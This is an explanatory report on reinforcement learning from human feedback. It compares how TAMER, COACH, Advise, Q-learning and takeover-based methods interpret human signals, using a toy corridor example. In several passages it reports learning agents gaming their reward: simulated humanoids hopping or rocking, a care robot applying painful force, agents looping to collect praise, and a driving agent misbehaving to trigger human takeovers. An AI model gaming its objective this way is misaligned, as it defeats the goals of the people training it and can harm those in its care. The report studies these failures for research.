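# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: the main algorithm families and what they assume

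## Learning a task from a person instead of a written reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a group of machine-learning methods in which a person's ratings, demonstrations, corrections or choices set the goal that a learning system pursues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system (the agent) acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A programmer writes the rule that sets the reward. RLHF replaces that rule with a person's feedback, or with a rule that a computer has learned from that feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists language models, image generators, game-playing agents and robots among the uses of RLHF. The public mostly knows RLHF through chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the idea is much older.

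### When a reward is hard to write

Some tasks come with an obvious reward. In chess, a win can count as +1 and a loss as −1. When a model writes software, the reward can come from running and testing its code. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reports that rewards based on running the code still dominate in that field, although rewards based on preferences are growing fastest.

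Driving has no built-in score to use as a reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists some of the things a driver trades off on a highway: following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of them. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed they could write those weights down. They granted that the true reward might be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but a program needs it as a function of things like position and speed.

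Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed the driving rewards in 19 publications and found reward shaping in 13 of them. Reward shaping means giving extra reward for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a car that loses reward with every lane change has a reason to stay in its lane even when a pedestrian nearby is acting unpredictably. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to specify in the reward what they want achieved and leave the how to the agent, because a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

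Knox and colleagues also drew up eight sanity checks, and most of the reward functions they examined failed the tests for the first three. One basic check is whether the reward function ranks two drives the same way people do when people agree that one is better. Driving rewards are hard to design partly because they have to serve passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators at once, and the reviewers found no research on measuring how well a candidate reward does that. Designers mostly train an agent, watch it, adjust the reward and try again. Rewards for small tasks can be hard to write too. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used a toy world called Hungry-Thirsty as its testbed because earlier work had shown practitioners struggling to write rewards for it.

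Language models can now do much of the adjusting. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark from the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems in which a language model writes the reward as code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. These rewards typically far outperform human-written ones. But the process is still trial and error, and an agent can earn a high reward without doing what was intended, which is usually called reward hacking. On tasks that asked a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reward supplied with the task, and human raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies that earned about as much by hopping backwards and by rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a robot that had learned to scratch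 a patient's itch scored well on the supplied reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The basic case for human feedback is that people can often judge behaviour they could not specify. Anyone watching the humanoid hop backwards, for example, can tell that it isn't walking properly. People may not even need to be able to perform the behaviour themselves. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare the human trainer to a sports coach, who can help an athlete without matching the athlete's skill.

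Judging also has limits. When two of the benchmark's researchers rated videos for whether the robot had completed its task, their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple robot-arm tasks but only 0.36 on the care tasks. Two raters are very few, but the correlation was probably lower on the care tasks because contact force doesn't show on video, which would affect a larger group of raters too.

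### The Markov decision process and the corridor

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a full sequence of states and actions. A segment is any consecutive part of a trajectory.

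A very small MDP can show how most of the algorithms differ. A corridor has three cells, numbered 1 to 3, with a goal after cell 3. The agent normally starts in cell 1 and has two actions. *Forward* moves it to the next cell, or from cell 3 into the goal, which ends the episode. *Back* moves it to the previous cell, except in cell 1, where it stays put. A person wants the agent to reach the goal quickly.

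For this task a reward is easy to write, which makes it possible to check what an algorithm has recovered from the person. The usual choice for mazes is −1 for every step. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of rewards along its run:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1 (no discounting), the direct run from cell 1 has a return of −3, and each extra step lowers the return by 1.

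Suppose the designer gives +1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. With γ = 1, every run that reaches the goal has a return of 1, however many steps it takes, so the agent has no reason to hurry. With γ = 0.9, the direct three-step run is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and a run that first wastes one step is worth 0.73, so the agent does better by hurrying. With γ = 0, the agent counts only the reward for its next action, so it can choose correctly in cell 3, but in cells 1 and 2 both actions have a value of 0. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a task never ends, as Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. One can read γ as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step.

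### Q-values and advantages

The Q-function of a policy, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′)]

An action is worth the reward it earns now plus the discounted value of the best action in the state it leads to. In the corridor, with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 1, we can calculate these values by working backwards from the goal. Forward in cell 3 reaches the goal, so it is worth −1. Forward in cell 2 leads to cell 3, so it is worth −1 + (−1) = −2. Back in cell 3 leads to cell 2, so it is worth −1 + (−2) = −3. An agent that has these values can act well by picking the action with the higher value in each cell.

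The value of a state, V^π(s), is the average of its Q-values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. Subtracting it from an action's Q-value gives the advantage, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which measures how much better that action is than the policy's average action in that state. The table compares the best policy (always forward) with an agent that flips a fair coin at every step.

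| Cell | Q-values under the best policy (forward / back) | Q-values under the coin-flip policy (forward / back) | Advantage of forward, best policy | Advantage of forward, coin-flip policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 / −4 | −11 / −13 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 / −4 | −7 / −13 | 0 | +3 |
| 3 | −1 / −3 | −1 / −11 | 0 | +5 |

In cell 3, going forward ends the episode, so it has the same Q-value under both policies. Its advantage is +5 for the coin-flipper and 0 for an agent that already goes forward every time. If a trainer praises a beginner warmly for stepping into the goal but stops once the beginner always does it, the praise behaves like an advantage, not a Q-value.

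### What an algorithm learns, and from which behaviour

An on-policy algorithm learns only from what the current policy does. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from other behaviour, such as old runs or a person's demonstrations. If the coin-flipping agent wanders the corridor for long enough, SARSA, an on-policy method, will fill the table with the coin-flip policy's values, while Q-learning, which is off-policy, will fill it with the best policy's values from the same experience. Kaufmann and colleagues note that on-policy training is usually more stable, but off-policy training makes better use of data because it can store and reuse past steps.

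Both of these methods learn a Q-function and derive the policy from it. Policy-search methods adjust the policy directly, and actor-critic methods learn both a policy and a value function. All of them can be model-free, meaning the agent doesn't represent how the environment works. A model-based agent has a dynamics model, either given or learned, that predicts where each action leads. With a correct model of the corridor and the reward, it could calculate the whole table before taking a step. A model-free agent has to walk up and down the corridor first to learn those values. These extra trials matter little in the corridor, but they matter a lot on a physical robot because each one takes time.

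### The same task without a reward

An MDP without its reward function, which Abbeel and Ng write as MDP\R, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, starting states and a discount factor. The corridor still works as before, but nothing in it makes the goal better than cell 1. That information has to come from the person, who can supply it in several ways.

With evaluative feedback, the person watches the agent step forward and presses a button for "good". With a demonstration, the person takes the controls and walks from cell 1 straight to the goal. With a correction, the person changes something the agent did, such as replacing a run in which it moved back and forth between cells 1 and 2 with a direct one. Kaufmann and colleagues use "correction" only for changes made afterwards and call changes made while the agent is acting "interventions", but in robotics "correction" often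 covers both. A person may correct a robot by pushing its arm. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the option of moving the objects around the robot. With a comparison, the person sees two runs and picks the better one.

These signals carry different information even when the same person gives them for the same goal. A demonstration or correction shows that the person prefers one run to others from the same starting state. A comparison can involve any two runs, so it can also show that starting in cell 3 and finishing in one step is better than starting in cell 1 and finishing in three. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the possible rewards further than demonstrations or corrections can. The proof concerns what comparisons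 across all possible runs could reveal, but a single comparison reveals very little, so a person may have to answer many.

### Two questions that separate the families

Suppose the agent steps forward in cell 2 and the person presses "good". An algorithm might treat the press as a reward for this one step, to be added to later rewards. It might instead treat it as a judgement of the action's whole value, in which case the person has already looked ahead to the goal, and adding up later presses would count the future twice. Or it might treat it as an advantage, meaning that the action was better than what the agent usually does in that cell.

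The same button press can be interpreted in different ways, which lead to different behaviour. TAMER, introduced by Knox and Stone in 2009, and COACH, introduced by MacGlashan and colleagues in 2017, both learn from evaluative feedback. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, TAMER interprets that feedback as optimal action values, while COACH interprets it as advantages. Methods that learn from demonstrations also differ in what they assume. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, from 2000, assumes the observed behaviour is optimal and looks for the reward it optimises. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to optimise a reward and may not succeed.

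The second question is whether the algorithm learns a reward function, a Q-function, a policy, or some combination from the feedback. This is separate from what the feedback measures, and mixing up the two causes confusion in the literature. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER as a method that replaces the reward, because the agent maximises a learned prediction of the person's feedback instead of a task reward. This classification describes how the agent uses the signal, while the survey's "optimal action values" describes what the signal means, so the two don't contradict each other.

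| Feedback | What the algorithm takes it to measure | What it learns | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Reward for the last step | Q-function | Q-learning with a human reward |
| Evaluative | Value of the action, future included | Predictor of the person's feedback | TAMER |
| Evaluative | Advantage over the current policy | Policy | COACH |
| Demonstration | Near-optimal behaviour under a hidden reward | Reward, then policy | Apprenticeship learning |
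| Demonstration | Behaviour to reproduce | Policy or Q-function | Imitation learning |
| Correction | An improvement on what the agent did | Reward or policy | Mostly systems that combine several signals |
| Comparison | Noisy choice between two behaviours | Reward model, then policy | Reward modelling |
| Comparison | Noisy choice between two behaviours | Policy | Direct training on comparisons |

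The noisy choice in the last two rows usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one option depend on the difference between the two options' scores. Some researchers treat every kind of feedback as this kind of noisy choice. Model-based methods have no separate row because a dynamics model can be added to almost any method in the table.

### What the name covers

Researchers disagree about how much of this table should be called RLHF. Much of the early work on comparisons used the name "preference-based reinforcement learning", an approach that two groups introduced independently in 2011. The term RLHF came later and at first meant the same thing. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, often cited as the founding work of RLHF, used the older term.

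Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF broadly, as any approach in which human feedback defines the agent's objective, but survey a much narrower field. They concentrate on methods that learn a reward model interactively during training, from a person who is the only source of the goal and who need not always be present. This excludes imitation learning and pure inverse reinforcement learning, where the algorithm infers a reward from demonstrations alone. They treat demonstrations separately because demonstrations generally do not determine a unique reward, they require someone who can do the task well, an agent that learns from them struggles to outperform its teacher, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Other work has a wider scope. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, uses nine dimensions to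 classify types of feedback.

From here on, this report uses RLHF in the broad sense, which includes any human signal that defines the goal, such as a press of a reward button or a recorded demonstration. It excludes hints that only speed up an agent that already has a written reward. The objections to including demonstrations are good, but they concern how much a demonstration reveals about the goal, and the same question applies to button presses and comparisons. Working systems also combine demonstrations with other signals. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues started their reward model from demonstrations and refined it with comparisons, so a narrow definition would cover only part of their training data.

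## Q-learning with a person supplying the reward

The most direct way to train an agent from a person's button presses is to take an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and feed it the presses in place of the reward. Q-learning is a common choice. It keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then changes the entry for that state and action:

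Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The part in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this gap that the update adds to the old estimate. With a human trainer, the only change to the algorithm is that r becomes the number attached to the person's latest signal, such as +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for silence.

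In the corridor, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and a table of zeros, the agent steps from cell 3 into the goal, the person presses "good", and the value of moving forward in cell 3 rises to 0.5. On the next run, the agent steps forward from cell 2, the person presses "good" again, and the value of moving forward in cell 2 rises to 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.725. The person praised both steps equally, but the earlier step now has the higher value because Q-learning has added some of the later praise to it.

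Replacing the written reward with a person's signal is easy to program, but it assumes that the signal behaves like a written reward. The signal should be stationary, meaning the same action in the same state earns the same signal on average throughout training. It should refer to the action the agent has just taken. It should also make sense to add up over time, so that a run with ten presses of "good" is better than a run with three. This last assumption looks doubtful even in the corridor, where the best possible run has only three steps to praise.

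### What people do with a reward button

An early trial took place in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users chat and act out emotions by typing verbs. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a software agent that spent five months of 2000 there, learning which of nine actions people liked, such as introducing two users to each other or changing the subject to sports. Cobot used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly, but it treated the human signal as Q-learning would, crediting each reward to the latest action and passing some of it back to earlier ones. Cobot took 63,123 actions, for which 254 users gave 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every 20 actions.

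Cobot's average reward fell over those months, even though it learned to match the preferences of users who had clear ones. Isbell and colleagues attributed the decline to users getting bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and to satisfied users tending to stop giving feedback. Some people also rewarded Cobot's replies to them, which came from a separate program, and the learning algorithm credited those rewards to the last action Cobot had taken unprompted.

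In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested whether people give the kind of reward that Q-learning expects. They built a video game, Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. Sophie has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Sophie learned by standard Q-learning with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. If she put the eggs in the oven or caused a similar disaster, she lost 1 point and the task restarted.

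The 18 participants rated their own experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average. They could drag the mouse up or down to send Sophie a reward between −1 and +1, but could not give instructions. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The algorithm ignored these clicks, but the researchers recorded them to find out what people meant. All but one participant taught Sophie the task. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

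The instructions described the signal as feedback, but many participants used it to give directions. For eight of them, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 participants praised an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf in front of Sophie, which can only be a hint to pick it up. Q-learning applies such a hint to the action just taken. If the corridor agent has just stepped back from cell 2 and the person presses "good" to encourage a forward step next, the update raises the value of stepping back.

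On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. Some said in interviews that they expected her to learn better from praise. Punishment may also have seemed useless to them, because a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to it.

The reward signal also changed over time. Rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, apparently because participants had noticed that their feedback was working. Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire and give less feedback. Many participants tried clicking on objects early on and gave up when it made no difference. The same action by Sophie could therefore earn different rewards depending on what the trainer believed about her at the time. For the next version, the researchers planned to add a mouse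 button for guidance, a separate channel for encouragement, and an "undo" response to punishment.

Seventeen of 18 people succeeded, so Q-learning can evidently work in a small task despite a good deal of this. But the preference for praise is more dangerous than it looks.

### Positive circuits

Suppose the corridor's trainer gives +1 for every forward step and 0 for every back step. In cell 3, going forward earns 1 and ends the run. If the agent steps back to cell 2 instead, it earns 0, then 1 for returning to cell 3, then 1 for entering the goal. That detour is worth γ + γ², which is greater than 1 when γ is above about 0.618. In that case, each further detour also increases the return, so the agent does best by never finishing. Going back and forth forever is worth γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, which equals γ / (1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 that is 4.74, compared with 1 for going straight to the goal.

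| γ | Forward in cell 3, run ends at goal | Back in cell 3, run ends at goal | Forward in cell 3, restart after goal | Back in cell 3, restart after goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.71 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 | 100 | 99 |

(Each entry assumes that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.)

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) calls such a loop a positive circuit. To break it at γ = 0.9, the trainer would have to punish each back step with more than 0.71 or reward the final step with more than 4.74. At γ = 0.99 the final reward would have to exceed 49.7, and without discounting no finite final reward would be enough.

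The last two columns show another solution, which is to make the task continuing instead of episodic. The agent returns to cell 1 after reaching the goal, so reaching it no longer ends the rewards. Going forward then earns 1 at every step, forever, and each step back loses the agent exactly one reward.

Knox and Stone found the preference for praise in older data too. In 45 of 46 earlier training sessions, on Tetris and the mountain car task, the trainer's positive rewards added up to more than the negative ones, and in the remaining session they were equal. They also noticed that earlier systems had used unusually low discount factors (γ), a pattern nobody had previously pointed out or explained. With a written reward, γ is rarely below 0.9. Cobot used 0.7, the kitchen study 0.75, and others 0.75 or 0.9. One system used 0.99, but its time steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second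 away was weighted by only about 0.13. TAMER uses 0.

### Testing the discount factor

Knox and Stone first trained new agents, with different discount factors, on reward models learned from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to rock its way up a hill. At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents that never reached the top collected more predicted human reward than the ones that did. However, these trainers had originally taught a myopic agent and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently.

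To check this, the researchers had people train agents live at each discount factor, using a new algorithm called VI-TAMER. It learns to predict the person's reward as TAMER does, spreading each key press over the last few steps to allow for reaction time. It then treats the prediction as the reward and plans with a given model of the environment, using value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state. In the test, a grid world with 30 states, VI-TAMER updated every state about 40 times during each 0.8-second step. This kept the agent nearly optimal for the reward it had learned so far, so any failure at the task had to come from the objective.

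The shortest path to the goal in the grid took 19 steps, and trainers recruited online gave reward with two keys, worth +1 and −1. In the episodic version, with 42 trainers after filtering, success fell steadily as γ rose. Of the 42 learned reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Most trainers working with γ at 0.99 or above adapted by giving more punishment than praise, but half of all trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit.

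In the continuing version, with 107 trainers, agents instead did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and those with γ = 0.99 fully succeeded most often. This was the first time a far-sighted agent had learned reliably from live human reward.

Being far-sighted also helped agents reach the goal when conditions changed. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained agents from ten cells off the best path. Of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. When the researchers blocked the usual route, nine of the 19 found a way round. Only one agent managed this at γ = 0.9, one at γ = 1, and none at lower values. A far-sighted agent can learn where the trainer wants it to go as well as which steps the trainer likes, which is all a myopic agent learns.

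Sweeping through every state is feasible only in small tasks. In larger ones, algorithms mostly update states near the agent, and Q-learning updates only where the agent has been. Knox and Stone tried a version of VI-TAMER with this local bias in the continuing task at γ = 0.99. Its agents took 272 steps on average to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for full sweeps, and far fewer of them reached it ten times. All values started at 0 and most human reward was positive, so familiar states looked better than unvisited ones. The agent then stayed where it was, and the trainer never had a chance to praise the steps near the goal.

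Another experiment added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was, and falling in either ended the run or sent the agent back to the start. In the episodic version, the locally biased agent did better than the one with full sweeps, probably because it was worse at finding positive circuits. More thorough optimisation therefore helps only if the objective is right. Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for practical use and far-sighted learning in continuing tasks for research.

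### Advise: labels instead of rewards

Another option is to keep the person's signal out of the reward altogether. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) describes a shift in this direction, from using critique as a reward to using it as information about the policy. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced an algorithm called Advise that treats "right" and "wrong" as noisy labels on actions. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given state. The probability that the action is right is then

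C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and two net "right" labels, this gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. A third net label would raise it to 0.98. If labels are no better than coin flips (C = 0.5), the result is 0.5 for any number of labels.

Advise multiplies these probabilities by those of a Q-learner that is learning from a written reward at the same time. The Q-learner keeps a probability distribution over each Q-value, from which it estimates how likely each action is to be the best. Suppose the Q-learner gives forward in cell 2 a probability of 0.4, while the labels give it 0.94. Multiplying the two for each action and rescaling gives forward about 0.91. As the agent gains experience, the Q-learner's probabilities move toward 0 or 1 and can outweigh a few mistaken labels. Advise is a borderline case of RLHF because it uses a written reward, but its method of interpreting labels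 doesn't require one.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. With a correct label after every action, it clearly beat three methods that first convert labels into numerical rewards. When half the actions got a label and 80% of those labels were correct, Advise was best in Frogger but came behind two of the three in Pac-Man. Converting labels into rewards also caused a familiar problem in Frogger, where adding a human reward larger than 1 to the game's own could trap the agent in endless loops, so the researchers had to keep it at 1.

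One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that counting labels still turns them into values. In a sense it does, but Advise keeps a separate count for each action in each state and never adds it to the counts of later states, so the agent gains nothing by returning for more praise.

One weakness of these experiments is that the teacher was a program whose errors were random and whose reliability was known. Real trainers make systematic errors. Someone who says "right" to encourage the next step, as the kitchen participants did, will repeatedly mislabel the same action, and each mislabel will raise the formula's estimate of the probability that the action is correct. Advise also ignores silence, which can mean approval, boredom or inattention. In 2015, Cederborg and colleagues studied how to interpret it.

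### Proxy value propagation: takeovers as Q-values

A person supervising a driving agent can take the wheel as well as tell it that it is wrong. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) turn each takeover into two labels, a target Q-value of +1 for the action the person took and −1 for the action the agent would have taken. The method uses no reward. The rest of the learning comes from temporal-difference learning, which uses the Q-learning update without r to move each action's value towards the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

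Suppose the agent in cell 2 is about to step back and the person moves it forward instead. Moving forward from cell 2 then gets a target of +1, and moving back gets −1. At γ = 0.9, the value of moving forward from cell 1 moves towards 0.9, because it leads to a state with a good action, so the agent learns to go forward from cell 1 without a label there. But one takeover isn't enough, because moving back from cell 3 also leads to cell 2. Its value moves towards 0.9 too, while entering the goal is worth 0 if the end of a run counts as zero. The agent would therefore turn round at cell 3 until the person took over there as well.

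Peng and colleagues tried a simpler design that gave a reward of +1 whenever the person was driving, but the agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would always take over. Ordinary Q-learning can't apply a matching penalty of −1 to the agent's rejected action, because the car never carries out that action and the resulting state is unknown. Labelling the Q-value directly avoids the problem.

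In the MetaDrive driving simulator, the method reached the destination in 86% of test drives after 40,000 training steps, with a person driving for 14,600 of them. The same base algorithm, trained on the simulator's written reward without a person, reached 70% after a million steps, with over 20 times as many crashes during training. Without temporal-difference learning, the human-trained agent's success rate was 22%. That figure comes from a single run, but the large drop suggests that spreading the labels to other states accounts for much of the method's success. The driver has to be skilled and attentive throughout, because poor driving damages what the agent learns.

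*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025), from the same group, addresses some of these limits. It extends the method to a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot, and adds a term that makes the policy copy the person's actions directly. Training took under 15 minutes, about seven of them under human supervision. The resulting policy drove down a clear corridor in all 20 trials, while pure copying from a similar amount of human data succeeded in a quarter of them. With a person walking around the robot, the success rates were 90% and 45%.

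Watching an agent without a break is tiring, so Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, have the agent ask for help. They reverse the labels so that a high Q-value means a person would probably step in. The agent asks when the value passes a threshold, and asks less often as its actions come to match the person's. The researchers report a 40% improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency over a method that asks for help when the agent is uncertain.

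When a person takes over, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, predict where the car would have gone and assume that the person would prefer the same correction in the next few predicted states. They train the policy on these comparisons, without a Q-function. With a real person supervising 10,000 steps in MetaDrive, this reached 76% success, against 46% for proxy value propagation, and needed fewer human actions. Using four predicted states worked best in MetaDrive, since a correction that suits the current bend may be wrong further on.

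*UniIntervene* (2026) automates some of the takeovers. It trains a proxy value function, freezes it, and uses it to train a module that monitors the recent trend in value. When the trend indicates trouble, a learned recovery behaviour overrides the policy. A person can still take over if that doesn't resolve the problem.

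## Feedback read as a judgement of each action: TAMER and COACH

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", treats each feedback signal as a complete judgement of a recent action. The agent learns to predict these judgements and picks the action it predicts the trainer will rate highest. Q-learning would instead add later praise to earlier praise, which is a mistake if the trainer has already considered the action's later effects.

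### How TAMER learns

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that the trainer's signals follow some function H(s, a), and the agent learns an estimate of it, Ĥ. At each time step, the agent checks whether the trainer has sent a signal, h. If so, it moves its prediction for the action just taken towards h:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)]

The agent then takes the action with the highest Ĥ in its new state. The update doesn't depend on the next state, so learning Ĥ is ordinary regression, or fitting a function to examples of its output. In larger tasks, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features instead of a table, so a judgement of one situation carries over to similar ones.

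In the corridor, with α = 0.5 and all predictions at zero, one press of "good" for each of the last two steps raises both predictions to 0.5, whereas Q-learning gave the earlier step 0.725. In cell 3, the agent now predicts 0.5 for going forward and 0 for going back, so it enters the goal. It doesn't count the praise it could collect by staying in the corridor, so it has no incentive to walk in a positive circuit.

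In most reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task might be due to any of the earlier actions. But an attentive trainer responds within a second or so, so the feedback can only be about the last few actions. Knox and Stone therefore saw no need for discounting. The trainer's judgements already define a policy, and adding them up over time would only add computation.

The agent skips the update when the trainer is silent, since the trainer may have looked away or may have stopped training because they are satisfied. It also never explores at random. If the trainer keeps punishing an unwanted action, the agent's predicted feedback for that action eventually drops below its prediction for another, and the agent tries the other action. This works only if the trainer knows that a better action exists.

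### Matching a late signal to an action

When an agent acts several times a second, the trainer's signal arrives after the agent has begun a later step. Knox and Stone assume that each signal concerns a single step, but they don't know which one, so they divide the credit among steps using a probability distribution over reaction times. Each step's credit is the probability, under that distribution, that the trainer was reacting to a moment within that step.

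In mountain car, their hill-climbing task, the car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that all delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, the credit works out like this:

| When the step took place | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 0.375 |
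| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 0.375 |

The agent averages the features of these steps, weighted by credit, and makes one update for the average.

### Tetris and mountain car

Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained mountain car agents, using one key for praise and one for punishment. They knew nothing about the algorithm, and at least a quarter in each task couldn't program. Everyone had at least one practice run. The table compares their Tetris agents with earlier ones that learned from the game's score.

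| Method | Lines per game by game 3 | Best lines per game | Games needed for the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Cross-entropy policy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster, but policy search eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The experiment can't show whether the limit on TAMER's performance came from the trainers' judgement or from the simple linear model used to represent it.

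In mountain car, TAMER outperformed SARSA, which learned from the written reward, for the first five episodes. After that, a version of SARSA tuned for 20 episodes caught up. Agents trained by the five best trainers stayed ahead of the tuned SARSA throughout, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than it. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

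### The same step, rated differently

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which would make H change over time. They chose a learning method that could follow gradual changes, but didn't test whether trainers' standards actually rise. Other researchers had seen trainers give less feedback as training went on, though fatigue could also explain that.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They rated every step on a slider from punishment to reward, coded as −50 to 50. The dog followed a script whatever the ratings. In its first two runs it was bad (walked straight through the green squares), alright (avoided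 them by a long detour) or good (took the shortest permitted route). In the third run every dog took the long detour, so all participants rated the same first step.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before and to criticize it otherwise. Fatigue can't explain this, because tired trainers would give weaker ratings, not opposite ones.

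MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that human feedback resembles an advantage, which compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour, but the match isn't exact. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage of starting it is about zero, yet people rated that step −18.3. They may have been comparing the step with the best route as well as with the dog's habits. The advantage should also be lowest for the good dog, which got worse, but its ratings didn't differ significantly from the alright dog's.

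### Deriving COACH

COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", is an actor-critic method in which a person replaces the critic. It starts from the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ to increase the expected return ρ:

∇ρ = Σ over s of d(s) · Σ over a of ∇π(a | s) · Q^π(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted. The agent can't try every action in every state at once, so it updates after each action it takes. It takes some actions more often than others, and dividing by the action's probability corrects for that:

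Δθ = α · [∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)] · Q^π(s, a)

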